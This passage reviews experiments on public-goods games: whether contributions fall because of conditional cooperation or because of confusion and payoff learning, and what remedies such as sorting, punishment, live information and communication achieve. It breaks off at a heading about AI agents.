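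Participants played the standard public-goods game. The instructions explained that each computer would contribute a random amount between 0 and 20 and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake. Before continuing, participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with only computers. They earned real money from both tables, so anyone who entered a contribution above zero in the table for computers would lose 0.6 points on every token without benefiting anyone else.

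| | Human partners | Computer partners |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Exact matchers in every row | 10% | 8% |
| Average entry (of 20 tokens) | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Only 7 percent of the participants cooperated conditionally with people and contributed nothing when playing with computers, as someone who understands the game and cares about fairness should. Sixty-five percent cooperated conditionally with both. The researchers also gave 64 participants a contribution table already filled with zeros, so that free riding took no effort. Fifty-eight percent of them still changed the entries so that their contributions rose with the computers' contributions.

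The 7 percent figure may understate how common social motives are. Someone who gives 8 tokens when other people average 10, but 2 tokens when computers average 10, clearly treats the two differently. She is left out of the 7 percent because she gave more than zero when playing with computers. The averages are more informative, but they still fit poorly with the usual interpretation, since people gave computers 89 percent as much as they gave each other.

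The social share of giving may be larger than the remaining 11 percent, because motives need not add up, as in Katuščák and Miklánek's Prague experiment. Someone may match people's contributions because she wants to be fair, but match computers' contributions because she has a table with 21 rows to fill in and doesn't know how else to do it.

The Lausanne researchers consider another possibility, that people are so used to cooperating that they do it even with machines. They reply that people could just as easily misapply the habit in a one-off game with strangers, so experiments with people would not measure considered preferences either. That is a fair point about what the table measures, but it matters less for predicting contributions, because matching others out of habit will start a downward spiral just as matching on principle will.

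Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, got a different result in two experiments modelled on the 2016 experiment. Participants had to pass a quiz on the payoffs before starting. They gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of types also differed. The researchers suggest that social norms may explain most of what participants still gave to computers.

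### What players see between rounds

A contribution table records a single decision, so it cannot show why contributions fall over time. In the usual repeated game, players learn after each round what the others gave and what they themselves earned, and average contributions could fall in response to either.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated reacting to others from learning the game by varying the information players received. The 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, using the Zurich instructions translated into French. Some groups saw only what the others had contributed, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both, and some saw nothing until the end.

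| What players saw after each round | Groups | Change in contributions per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about −1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about −3.4 | 65% |

(The first and last changes follow from the differences between treatments that Burton-Chellew and Guérin report.)

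Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent of the endowment among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only what the others gave. The gap of 1.7 points a round is statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.7.

This comparison does not cleanly separate the two explanations, because a player can work out what the others gave from her own earnings. If she gave 10 tokens, kept 10 and earned 24 points, the project must have paid her 14. At 0.4 points per token, it held 35 tokens, so the other three gave 25. A conditional cooperator who did this calculation would respond to the others even though she saw only her own earnings.

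The better comparison is between players who saw only the others' contributions and players who also saw their own earnings. Anyone who understands the game can calculate her earnings from the contributions, so showing them to her adds no information. Yet contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster among players who saw their earnings, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.5. If players fully understood the payoffs and were only reacting to each other, contributions should have fallen at the same rate in both groups. Learning is the obvious explanation, although seeing one's own earnings may also draw attention to money and away from the group.

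Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, independently found a similar result in a different, competitive game, where participants who could see information about their own payoffs cooperated less in the long run.

### Does a non-significant difference refute conditional cooperation?

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also claim that seeing what others gave had a negligible effect. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups that saw nothing, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.197). They take this as strong evidence against conditional cooperation.

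That conclusion is too strong. The confidence interval consistent with the paper's test runs from a decline about 2.2 points a round faster to one half a point slower. (The published version is missing a minus sign.) The interval includes zero, but also an effect larger than the 1.5 points that earnings added. Over nine rounds, 2.2 points a round would add up to 18 percent of the endowment. With only 21 groups in the treatment without information, the experiment had roughly a 60 percent chance of detecting a real effect of 1.5 points a round.

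The share of the decline attributed to social information also depends on the order in which the two kinds of information are added. Starting from no information, showing players the others' contributions adds 0.9 points a round to the decline, and then showing them their earnings adds another 1.5. In the reverse order, earnings add 2.6 points and the others' contributions add nothing. But players who saw their earnings could already infer the others' average, so the second result is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation than it looks.

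Contributions fell by about one point a round even when players received no feedback. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that these players used the time to think and reread the instructions, which were always available in a help box. In Neugebauer and colleagues' experiment in Bari, contributions stayed roughly level without feedback, but that treatment had only 18 students, so a decline of one point a round would have been hard to detect.

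### What the players understood

Before the nine rounds with other people, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had everyone play one round with three computers that contributed at random. Eighty-two percent gave something, and the average contribution was 8.2 tokens, or 41 percent of the endowment. When they played with computers again after the nine rounds, the average fell to between 27 and 35 percent, depending on the treatment. It fell most among players who had been shown their earnings. If players had only become more pessimistic about other people, their contributions in the computer rounds should not have changed.

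But the same figures are also hard to explain by learning alone. Players who saw only their earnings gave 18 percent in their last round with people, then at least 27 percent with the computers. Someone who has learned that giving lowers their earnings should not give more to a machine. These players may have responded to the new start, or they may have expected computers choosing at random to give about half and raised their own contributions accordingly.

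Answers to a question at the end fit that second explanation. The experimenters asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should base her contribution on what the others contribute. Only 25 percent correctly said no, while 53 percent said yes and 19 percent said sometimes. If the people who said yes or sometimes meant it, they thought a player could earn more by giving when others give, as in a joint project that fails unless enough people take part.

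A selfish person who wrongly believes that matching others earns her more money would plan to contribute more when others contribute more, match the contributions of computers as well as people, and cut her contributions when the others cut theirs. She would be both confused and reacting to others. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations of the decline would work just as well for her as for someone who matches out of fairness, because the equations don't include motives. The two accounts therefore disagree more about why people match than about whether matching matters to the decline.

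The question is an imperfect measure of confusion, though. Among the 153 people who answered it correctly, 105 had given tokens to the computers before the game and 75 still did so afterwards. Those who gave either understood the payoffs only at the end or had some other reason for giving.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked 568 participants what had motivated them in the rounds with people. Fifty-four percent said making as much money as possible, and 6 percent wanted to earn more than the others. Twenty-eight percent wanted equal outcomes, and 12 percent wanted the group to earn as much as possible even at their own cost. This selfish majority is evidence against the view that most people are fair-minded, although the 40 percent with other motives is a large minority, and people who began as cooperators and gave up may well have described how they felt at the end.

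### A game without other people

Experiments with computer partners still describe the game in terms of groups and contributions. Burton-Chellew and West removed that language with a "black box". In each round, participants decide how many virtual coins to put into a box and see what comes out. They aren't told the formula, so they can improve only by trial and error. In the original version, the box secretly connects them to other participants in an ordinary public-goods game.

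In Burton-Chellew and West's first black-box experiment, inputs started at 40 to 50 percent and fell to about 15 percent by round 16. Contributions in an ordinary game followed almost the same path. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022), they argue that this similarity does not show that players in the ordinary game learn by trial and error, but that researchers can no longer treat the decline alone as a sign of social motives.

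Trial and error works only if players can see the effect of their own choices. In the standard game, a player who contributes all 20 tokens instead of none loses 12 points, while the other three can add anything from 0 to 24 points to her earnings. Her own choice therefore controls 12 of the 36 points by which her earnings can vary, or a third. Burton-Chellew and West call this share her influence:

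influence = (1 − MPCR) / [(1 − MPCR) + MPCR × (group size − 1)]

The less a player loses by contributing, the harder that loss is for her to notice, because the others' contributions also change her payoff. The 2021 experiment tested this with three black boxes.

| Group size | MPCR | Influence | Inputs over 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Ended just over 50% |
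| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Ended just over 50% |

Players with little influence apparently learned nothing in 16 rounds, but they did learn, slowly, over more rounds. In the 2022 study, where the other group members were computers that played at random, some participants continued for 40 rounds. Final inputs in the 12-member box averaged 9.7 coins after 16 rounds and 5.4 after 40.

### The 237 games

If players in ordinary public-goods games learn from their own payoffs, contributions should fall faster when a player's contribution has more influence on that player's payoff. Burton-Chellew and West tested this in 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at an average of 49 percent of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. They fell faster in smaller groups and when the return on contributions was lower. Influence predicted the speed of the decline better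 than group size and return did as separate variables.

Influence mattered less in experiments that showed players what each of their partners had earned. This makes sense if people learn from others. Within any group, whoever gave less earned more, and players who can see everyone's earnings don't have to discover this from their own. Conditional cooperators who understand the game should not need to see those earnings, although seeing a free rider's profit might annoy them more than just knowing about it.

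In ten games, the return per token was above 1, so contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. Contributions started at 66 percent and then tended to rise, faster where influence was greater. Generosity and fairness do not explain why players would keep a third of their tokens when contributing them earns everyone more, including themselves, but confusion does, and spite would too.

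The speed of decline in ordinary games is weaker evidence for learning than it seems. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion predicts that the return matters, although Burton-Chellew and West argue that inequality aversion predicts no effect of the return or the group size. In the model, a player matches others who all contribute the same amount if her dislike of being ahead, β, is above 1 minus the marginal per-capita return (MPCR). This threshold falls from 0.6 at a return of 0.4 to 0.2 at a return of 0.8, so more people should match at the higher return. That would slow the decline even if nobody learned anything.

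The effect of group size is harder to explain this way, because the threshold is the same in a group of three and a group of twelve. People who care about the total benefit might keep contributing for longer in larger groups, where each token earns more for the group. Burton-Chellew and West also tested a range of such social explanations and concluded that learning best explains the differences in how fast contributions fall. The comparison uses experiments that different teams designed for different purposes, so it cannot rule out other factors that vary with group size.

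Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, also compared an ordinary game with one in which players had limited information, but concluded the opposite, that cooperation and its decline are not purely an artefact of confusion. They found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions that economists attribute to conditional cooperators, and that confused players do not necessarily make cooperation look higher than it is. Burton-Chellew and West's summary of their earlier work leaves some room for this view, since players who could see others' contributions but not their earnings did respond to those contributions to some extent.

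### Telling people the answer

A more direct way to test for confusion is to explain the incentives to players. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, gave about half of their 93 students in Munich an extra paragraph of instructions. In it, they explained that a player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, and why. They also explained that the group earns most if everyone contributes everything, and that those who give more than the others earn less than them.

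Telling students in a paragraph that they would earn most by contributing zero made little difference. In the contribution table, 67 percent of those who had read the paragraph were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 percent of the rest. All of the students then played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with a return of 0.5. In the first round, those who had read the paragraph contributed about 8.9 of their 20 tokens, against 9.6 for the others. Contributions fell over the ten rounds, and the paragraph had no detectable effect on how fast. If players contribute because they do not know that it costs them money, the paragraph should have cut first-round contributions sharply.

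Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion is unlikely to explain these patterns, but they face the same problem as Burton-Chellew and Guérin, who argue the opposite. Over the ten rounds, students who read the paragraph gave 7.5 tokens on average and those who didn't gave 9.1. The difference is not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of about 3.4 tokens or more, which is over a third of the average. Adjusting for what students expected of each other lowers the detectable drop to 1.6 tokens. The adjustment may hide part of the effect, though, because students who had read the paragraph also expected 2.4 tokens less from the others.

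It is also unclear how much the students learned from the paragraph. Those who had read it answered 81 percent of the control questions correctly, compared with 75 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The paragraph may have had little effect on contributions because the students already understood the game, or because many still did not understand it after reading the paragraph.

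In fixed groups, a selfish student who fully understood the game might contribute at first to encourage the others. That motive cannot explain the contribution tables, because the students filled them in for a single round.

### What a comprehension check secures

Experimenters usually cite their control questions as evidence that participants were not confused. Wang and colleagues required participants in their two experiments to answer a quiz correctly before starting, and then found that only 2.5 to 4 percent misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 percent of participants in the second experiment answered a different question incorrectly.

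Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others contribute 30 in total. The similar-sounding question in the 2016 experiment was whether the best contribution depends on what the others contribute. Someone who understands the game should answer zero to the first and no to the second.

A person can calculate the payoff in a given case with a little arithmetic, and the quiz beforehand tests similar arithmetic. Knowing which contribution earns the most requires seeing that the answer is zero whatever the others contribute. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some participants may also think their own choice can influence the others within the same round. The ten questions that all the Zurich students answered correctly are also payoff calculations, so a perfect score shows that the students could work out what they would earn in a given case, but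 not that they knew contributing zero always earns the most.

Other researchers have found very different levels of understanding. Strømland and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, in which about 40 percent of 2,042 participants got a question like the first one wrong after passing a quiz. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports an online experiment that counted people as understanding the game only if they knew both what was best for themselves and what was best for the group. The share who did was 43 percent after short instructions, 32 percent after long ones with numerical examples, and 51 percent with an interactive tool. By contrast, in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent of participants said they had not fully understood the task.

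| Source | What participants had to do | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* | Say whether they had fully understood | 2.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Give the best contribution in one case | 2.5–4% |
| Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström | Answer a similar question | about 40% |
| *Is intuition really cooperative?*, long instructions | Know what is best for oneself and for the group | 68% |
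| Strømland and colleagues, on Wang and colleagues' second experiment | Say whether the best contribution depends on others | 74% |
| Burton-Chellew and Guérin | Answer the same question for a single round | 75% |

The early and later estimates of confusion therefore differ largely because researchers counted different things. Those who estimated 4 to 10 percent classified people by their contribution tables. Under this method, a selfish person who thinks they will earn more by matching others is classified as a conditional cooperator, because the contributions in their table rise with those of others.

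Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, raise two more objections to Wang and colleagues' claim. The experiments had no comparison group with a lighter quiz, so they cannot show that the strict one reduced confusion. And how many people seem confused depends on how the experimenter describes the game, for example as giving to a project or as taking from it. Wang and colleagues answered both letters. In the title of their reply to Strømland and colleagues, they argue that confusion "should be minimized rather than used to explain cooperation". This is sensible advice for designing experiments, but it does not settle how much confusion there was in past experiments.

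### Do people's schedules change as they play?

The spiral explanation assumes that players keep the same contribution schedule throughout, but Fischbacher and Gächter's students reported their schedules only once. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral had 134 people in Trento report theirs in every round.

They used a two-player game. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 to the other, who received three times the amount. One player moved first, and the second saw that transfer before choosing. Everyone stated what they would do as first mover and how they would respond to each possible transfer, and the computer then assigned the roles. Participants met a new partner in each of the ten rounds. They had all answered the control questions correctly and practised for four rounds against computers that played at random.

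Andreozzi and colleagues called a player stable if her first-round strategy was also the one she chose most often in the last five rounds.

| Strategy in round one | Players | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (always transfers nothing) | 35 | 77.1% |
| Exact matching | 54 | 29.6% |
| Imperfect matching | 33 | 48.5% |
| Hump-shaped | 10 | 30.0% |

Most of the change was from exact matching to selfishness, and the reverse hardly ever happened. Players' expectations do not fully explain this, because the odds that a player chose some form of conditional cooperation fell by about 16 percent a round even after controlling for expectations.

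In Muller and colleagues' 2008 experiment, most participants also changed type at some point over five rounds, but the overall mix of types stayed fairly stable. In Trento, the mix shifted towards selfishness. Five rounds may have been too few for such a shift to appear, or a difference between the two games may explain the different results.

The Trento results look like learning, and they suggest that confusion can take the form of perfect reciprocity. The players who switched to selfish strategies had started as perfect reciprocators. The number of random-looking strategies did not fall as the number of selfish ones rose, as it should have if confused people chose at random.

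Andreozzi and colleagues offer two other explanations. Cooperators might reciprocate a partner's character as well as their actions, and so stop cooperating once they have met enough selfish people. The researchers tested this by showing some first movers their partner's full set of responses. Those players changed no faster than the rest, which counts against the idea. Some players might also have cooperated early for strategic reasons, since they could later meet the same people or people who had played with them.

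Repeated questioning may also have contributed. Filling in the same table ten times, with a result after each, prompts people to reconsider more than an ordinary game does. In Zurich, students who filled in the table after playing ten rounds were hardly more selfish than those who filled it in before playing.

### When motivation wears out

*Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) supports neither account. The study followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone, typically of five people, for up to five years. Each group took out a loan together and repaid it monthly. If the group did not repay in full, none of its members could borrow again, so each had a reason to leave some of the repayment to the others.

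Repayment rates started high and fell over the course of a loan, by about 0.6 percentage points a month among groups that later took another loan. When a new loan began, rates jumped by about 4 points, although the members and the rules were mostly the same. They then fell again, faster with each new loan. This is the restart effect outside the laboratory, where the sums involved were about a quarter of a borrower's expected monthly profit.

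Sabin and colleagues argue that learning cannot be the main cause, because borrowers on their third or fourth loan should already know the rules. They think that the motivation to cooperate wears off. In interviews, borrowers described members who had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Staff reminded each group of its responsibilities before a new loan, which may be why repayments recovered.

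Their case against learning does not carry over directly to the laboratory. A member of a borrowing group can gain by paying if her payment keeps the group's credit alive, so she cannot learn that giving nothing is always the most profitable choice. But the study does show that cooperation can fall and recover repeatedly for a reason that most laboratory experiments do not consider, which is that a player may care less in round eight than she did in round one.

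### What a decisive experiment would need

Learning explains why a redundant display of earnings speeds up the decline, why contributions rise when giving is profitable, and why people give less to computers after playing with people. Conditional cooperation explains why students still gave almost half of their tokens after reading that giving nothing would earn them the most, and why high contributors keep giving when experimenters group them together, even though each could earn more by stopping. Both can explain why people give less when others give less, since confused players also match what others give.

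To separate the effects of reacting to others and learning the game, an experimenter would have to know that the players understand the game. A quiz does not establish this, and whether players give to computers is a stricter test. An experimenter could recruit only people who give nothing to computers, then see whether they match other people's contributions and whether their own contributions fall over ten rounds. In the Lausanne study, 17 percent of participants gave nothing to computers, so finding enough for 20 groups of four would mean screening about 480 people. About half of that 17 percent gave nothing to people either. Training players would be cheaper than screening, but the players in Trento had four practice rounds against computers, and most of them still began as conditional cooperators.

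The human and computer partners should also differ only in whether they benefit from contributions. For example, computers could replay the contributions of real groups to new participants, who know that they are playing with computers. Both sets of players would then see the same disappointing contributions, but only the real groups would be playing with people. If contributions fell equally fast in both sets, disappointment with other people could not be the main cause. Half of each set should see their own earnings and half should not, so that the effect of earnings can be measured separately.

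Judging by the variation in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's data, such an experiment would need about 140 groups of four per treatment, or 560 people, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 points a round. Their experiment had 21 groups without feedback. Drawing new partners every round would remove the motive to invest in the group, but it would require even more participants, because each independent observation would be a whole session instead of a group.

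## What keeps contributions from falling?

When some group members give less than others expected, the others give less in turn. Experimenters have tried to interrupt this decline by changing who is in the group, what members know about one another, how quickly they can respond, and what it costs to give nothing.

### Grouping people by what they gave

If free riders and weak matchers disappoint the strong matchers, one remedy is to keep them apart. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, did this with first-semester students in St. Gallen, who played in groups of three with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.6 per token. Everyone first played a single round without learning the result. The computer then ranked the students by what they had given and grouped the top three together, then the next three, and so on. The students saw what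 their new partners had given and played ten rounds with them. They had not known about the sorting in advance, so they could not have given generously just to get into a good group. A control sample played the ten rounds in random groups.

| | Gave in the single round | Sorted groups, ten-round average | Random groups, ten-round average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
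| Bottom third | 0.8 | about 8 | about 5 |
| All groups | – | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The bottom-third averages can be calculated from the other rows. The single-round column applies only to the sorted groups. Gächter and Thöni ranked the random groups afterwards by their contributions over the ten rounds, so the top row compares the sorted cooperators with the random groups that contributed most. The sorted cooperators still gave 4.3 tokens more.

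Sorting raised contributions more clearly than it stopped them from declining. Contributions in the random groups held fairly steady until round eight and then dropped, so there was little gradual decline to stop. The groups differed more clearly in the last round, when the median member of the top sorted groups still gave all 20 tokens and contributions in the bottom sorted groups collapsed.

Surprisingly, people in the bottom groups, who had given almost nothing in the single round, went on to give about 8 tokens a round. Gächter and Thöni suggest that these students realised there were no cooperators left to exploit, or suspected that some of their partners were pessimistic conditional cooperators worth encouraging. Encouragement needed only a small response to be worthwhile. Contributing a token lost a student 0.4 points, and each token a partner gave later returned 0.6, so a contribution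 broke even if it led the two partners together to give an extra two-thirds of a token. In the Zurich game, it had to lead to an extra 1.5 tokens.

The top groups were sorted and also knew about the sorting, and these are separate influences. Some of the random groups saw what their new partners had given in the single round, but their contributions did not differ significantly from those of groups that saw nothing, so information about a mixed group did little by itself. *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments* (Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe, 2007) reports that sorting can also work on people who are unaware of it. The study used a player's first contribution to measure how cooperative that player was, and compared random groups with groups of players who had made similar contributions. It found that cooperators became discouraged when they met uncooperative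 players.

People's first contributions may be a better basis for sorting them into groups than a long record. In 1999, Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann sorted people by their behaviour over ten rounds of a repeated game and found no effect. Gächter and Thöni think repeated play made it harder to tell who was cooperative, since a selfish player may give for strategic reasons and a disappointed cooperator may have stopped giving. Who does the sorting does not seem to matter much. In a meta-analysis, Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) found that groups people chose for themselves cooperated no more than groups the experimenter formed. They also surveyed 62 papers on group formation in social dilemmas and found that cooperators were highly sensitive to free riders under every kind of sorting.

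### Showing people one another's schedules

Conditional cooperators who give little because they expect little from the others might give more if they knew that the others were conditional cooperators too. Wolff tested this in *When best-replies are not in equilibrium* by showing players one another's contribution schedules.

He works out what such players should do by using an equilibrium among known schedules, a set of contributions in which each member gives what their own schedule prescribes in response to the others, so nobody wants to change. If three exact matchers play together, 0–0–0 is an equilibrium, but so are 8–8–8 and 20–20–20. If a free rider replaces one of them, each remaining matcher wants to give half of what the other gives, and only zero satisfies both. Imperfect matchers have less to gain from knowing one another's schedules. If all players follow the average Zurich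 schedule, the only equilibrium is 1.7 tokens each, the level to which their contributions would fall anyway.

For *What are the equilibria in linear public-good experiments?*, Wolff recruited people in Konstanz who had already taken part in at least one public-goods experiment. They played in groups of three with €20 each and a return of 0.5, and could give 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 euros. Each first filled in a schedule of what they would give for each of the 21 combinations of the other two players' contributions. Wolff used the schedules of all 236 participants to work out the equilibria of every group they could have formed. In 60 percent of these groups the only equilibrium was for everyone to give nothing, but 38 percent had several equilibria. In 21 percent of groups, members gave at least 80 percent of their money in one of the equilibria. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion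 predicts several equilibria in only 6 percent of groups.

A sizeable minority could therefore have cooperated. The participants then played one ordinary round with new partners. In 60 groups, members could first study both partners' complete schedules, and in 28 of these groups they could also press a button that listed every equilibrium. None of the 26 groups with more than one equilibrium reached any of their equilibria. Six of the other 34 groups settled on the equilibrium in which nobody gives anything.

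About 80 percent of players gave an amount that fitted their own schedule and at least one of their guesses about their partners, but the guesses were usually wrong. Participants could name up to four combinations and earned up to €20 for a correct one, yet about two-thirds never named what their partners actually gave. In groups with two or three free riders, 13 to 17 percent failed to name it (these figures come from only 14 people), against 83 to 93 percent in groups of three conditional cooperators. A free rider's schedule is enough to predict her contribution, but a conditional cooperator's contribution also depends on what she expects from people who are themselves trying to guess what she will do.

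Knowledge can also lower contributions. In groups whose only equilibrium was zero, 56 percent of players gave nothing when they could not see the schedules, and just over 70 percent did when they could. Average contributions were 30 percent of the endowment when players saw no schedules, 31 percent when they saw the schedules, and 22 percent when they also saw the list of equilibria. These averages are hard to compare because the draw had put more cooperative groups in some treatments than in others.

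Everyone played a single round, so the experiment cannot show whether known schedules would slow a decline over ten rounds. Repetition might help a group of strong matchers reach a high-contribution equilibrium, but it could equally lead them to a low one, since exact matchers have no reason to raise their contributions again once they expect less from others.

### Answering in real time

*Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism* (Levati and Zultan, 2009, a Hebrew University discussion paper) reports an experiment in Jena in which players had three minutes a round to raise their contributions one unit at a time by clicking a button. Half of the 36 groups saw every click as it happened, and the others learned the contributions only when the round ended. Seeing the clicks lets a conditional cooperator respond to what others have given instead of guessing,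 and risk a single unit before deciding about the next.

Each group had two members who received 15 units a round and two who received 5, and the return was 0.5. Groups with live information gave 24.9 of their 40 units on average, and groups without it gave 19.8. Contributions of zero made up 3 percent of decisions with live information and 15 percent without it. Almost all of the extra money came from the richer players, who gave 57 percent of their endowment instead of 41 percent.

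Levati and Zultan also checked whether players waited for one another. They counted how many group members, including the player herself, contributed between one of her clicks and the next, and compared the result with 30,000 random orderings of the same contributions. With live information, the poorer players averaged 2.31 members, more than in any of the random orderings, which averaged 2.08. Without it, players tended to click in bursts. But only a little under a third of the observations showed waiting that stood out clearly from chance, in the top tenth of random orderings.

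Contributions nevertheless fell over just four rounds in each half of the experiment, by about 0.9 units per player per round in a pooled estimate. After adjusting for the lower totals, Levati and Zultan found that players waited for one another as much as before, so the players were still cooperating conditionally, but at a lower level. Live information removes the need to guess, but the shortfall remains. Selfish players can also reason backward from the last click of a round, as they can from the last round of a game.

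### Paying to punish

The best-known remedy is to change the payoffs by letting players punish one another. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000 and 2002, players saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Contributions rose or stayed high with this option and fell without it. In the 2002 experiment no two players met twice, so punishers could not benefit later if the people they punished behaved better.

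Gächter and Thöni's study allows a direct comparison of punishment with sorting. In some of their sessions, a student could pay one point to take three from a partner. Random groups with this option gave 16.4 tokens out of 20, compared with 9.5 without it. The threat does not have to be large, because a player who keeps all 20 tokens earns only 8 points more than one who gives them all, and three punishment points take away 9.

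Punishment destroys money, however. If each player contributes seven more tokens, average earnings rise by about 5.5 points, since each token adds 0.8 points to the group's total. Each punishment point costs the group four points, one from the punisher and three from the target. If members assign an average of more than about 1.4 punishment points a round, they end up poorer than a group that cannot punish, despite contributing far more. The best random groups punished mainly in the first rounds and the last. The top sorted groups, which had no option to punish, contributed as much as the best random groups without the cost of punishment.

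The effect of punishment also depends on who can punish. The bottom sorted groups punished the most and still gave only 8.8 tokens, about what such groups gave without the option, while the least cooperative third of random groups with punishment gave 14.1. In both random and bottom sorted groups, members also punished some people who had contributed well. Researchers call punishment antisocial when the target gave at least as much as the punisher. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter compared students in 16 cities in 2008 and found antisocial punishment rare in some, such as Boston and Nottingham, and common in others, such as Athens and Muscat. The option to punish did much less for cooperation in the cities where antisocial punishment was common.

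Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, tested whether people who leave others to fund the project also leave them to pay for punishment. In their experiment, 184 students in Nottingham filled in contribution schedules and then played a single round with new partners, with or without punishment. Without punishment, the free riders gave 1.9 tokens and the conditional cooperators 7.4. With it, the free riders gave nearly as much as the conditional cooperators, whose own contributions did not change significantly. Punishment therefore stops the decline mainly by raising the free riders' contributions.

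Among students whose partner had given less than they had, 57 percent of the free riders paid to punish, compared with 44 percent of the conditional cooperators. In a second study with 272 students, Weber and colleagues varied how much a punishment point took from its target.

| Each point takes from the target | Free riders who punished | Conditional cooperators who punished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (first study) | 57% | 44% |
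| 3 points (second study) | 71% | 60% |
| 1 point (second study) | 39% | 29% |

In the last row, punishing cannot narrow the gap in earnings because both sides lose the same amount, but more than a third of the free riders still punished. None of the differences between the types is significant, and each comparison rests on 79 people or fewer, so the data rule out a large gap but not a small one. The table also leaves out free riders who kept everything, because no one could give less than they did. Weber and colleagues think that people who are happy to exploit others still dislike being exploited. Anger was associated with punishment in both types. *Supplementary Information for Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports that punishment was also associated with envy and jealousy among the free riders, but not significantly among the conditional cooperators.

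Most people do not punish when they have nothing to gain from it. In *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments with 4,320 participants. Two members of a group of three could each pay one unit to take three from the third. In the first experiment, 79 percent of potential punishers never punished. Of the 584 people who punished across both experiments, 43 percent did so only if the other punisher did too, 32 percent did so regardless, and 25 percent did so only if the other did not. A free rider may therefore go unpunished when people wait for someone else to start. These preferences were unrelated to conditional cooperation, which fits the finding from Nottingham.

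### Talking

Communication lets group members agree on a contribution beforehand, which changes what they expect of one another. Promises in these games are not binding, so a selfish player could agree to anything and then keep the money, but communication still increases cooperation. In a 2010 meta-analysis of social-dilemma experiments, Daniel Balliet put the average effect at about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), with a larger effect for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). Members can also criticize one another after contributing. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* compared groups whose members could only voice disapproval with groups whose members could pay to cut one another's earnings, and cooperation lasted better in the groups that could punish.

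### How large are the effects?

| Remedy | Game | Without | With | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, random groups | 3 players, return 0.6, ten rounds | 48% | 82% | +35 points |
| Sorting | Same | 48% | 70% | +22 points |
| Live information | 4 players, return 0.5, four rounds | 49% | 62% | +13 points |
| Known schedules | 3 players, return 0.5, one round | 30% | 31% | +1 point |

The figures are average contributions as shares of the endowment, so they don't show how fast contributions fell. Only the first two rows come from the same experiment, in which punishment raised contributions more than sorting did, but sorting cost nothing. By the same arithmetic as before, punishment leaves players better off than sorting only if they assign fewer than about half a punishment point each per round. The other rows differ in too many ways to rank precisely, and chance differences in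 group composition make the last one less certain. Balliet's figure for communication is in standard deviations and can't be converted to percentage points without knowing the spread of contributions in each experiment.

If contributions fall because confused players learn which choices earn the most, punishment should still work, because it changes what they learn. A player who gives nothing and loses nine points when her partners punish her can give more next time without understanding the game or caring about fairness. Live information may also help confused players if they copy the contributions on the screen, though they would still learn from their earnings between rounds. Known schedules would help them little. Communication could raise or lower contributions, since a player who understands the game can explain to the others that giving everything is best for the group or that giving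 nothing is best for each of them.

Gächter and Thöni argue that the effect of sorting is evidence against confusion, because if contributions were errors, there would be no obvious reason for group membership to matter. But players who wrongly believe that matching pays would also keep contributions high among generous partners. The effect is better evidence against payoff-based learning. When all three members give 20 tokens, each earns 36 points. A member who gives 10 instead earns 40, and because her partners' contributions hardly vary, she can easily see the gain. Someone who never gives less will not discover it, but these students had ten rounds in which to experiment, and at least half still gave everything in the last round.

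## How do AI agents behave in public-goods games?

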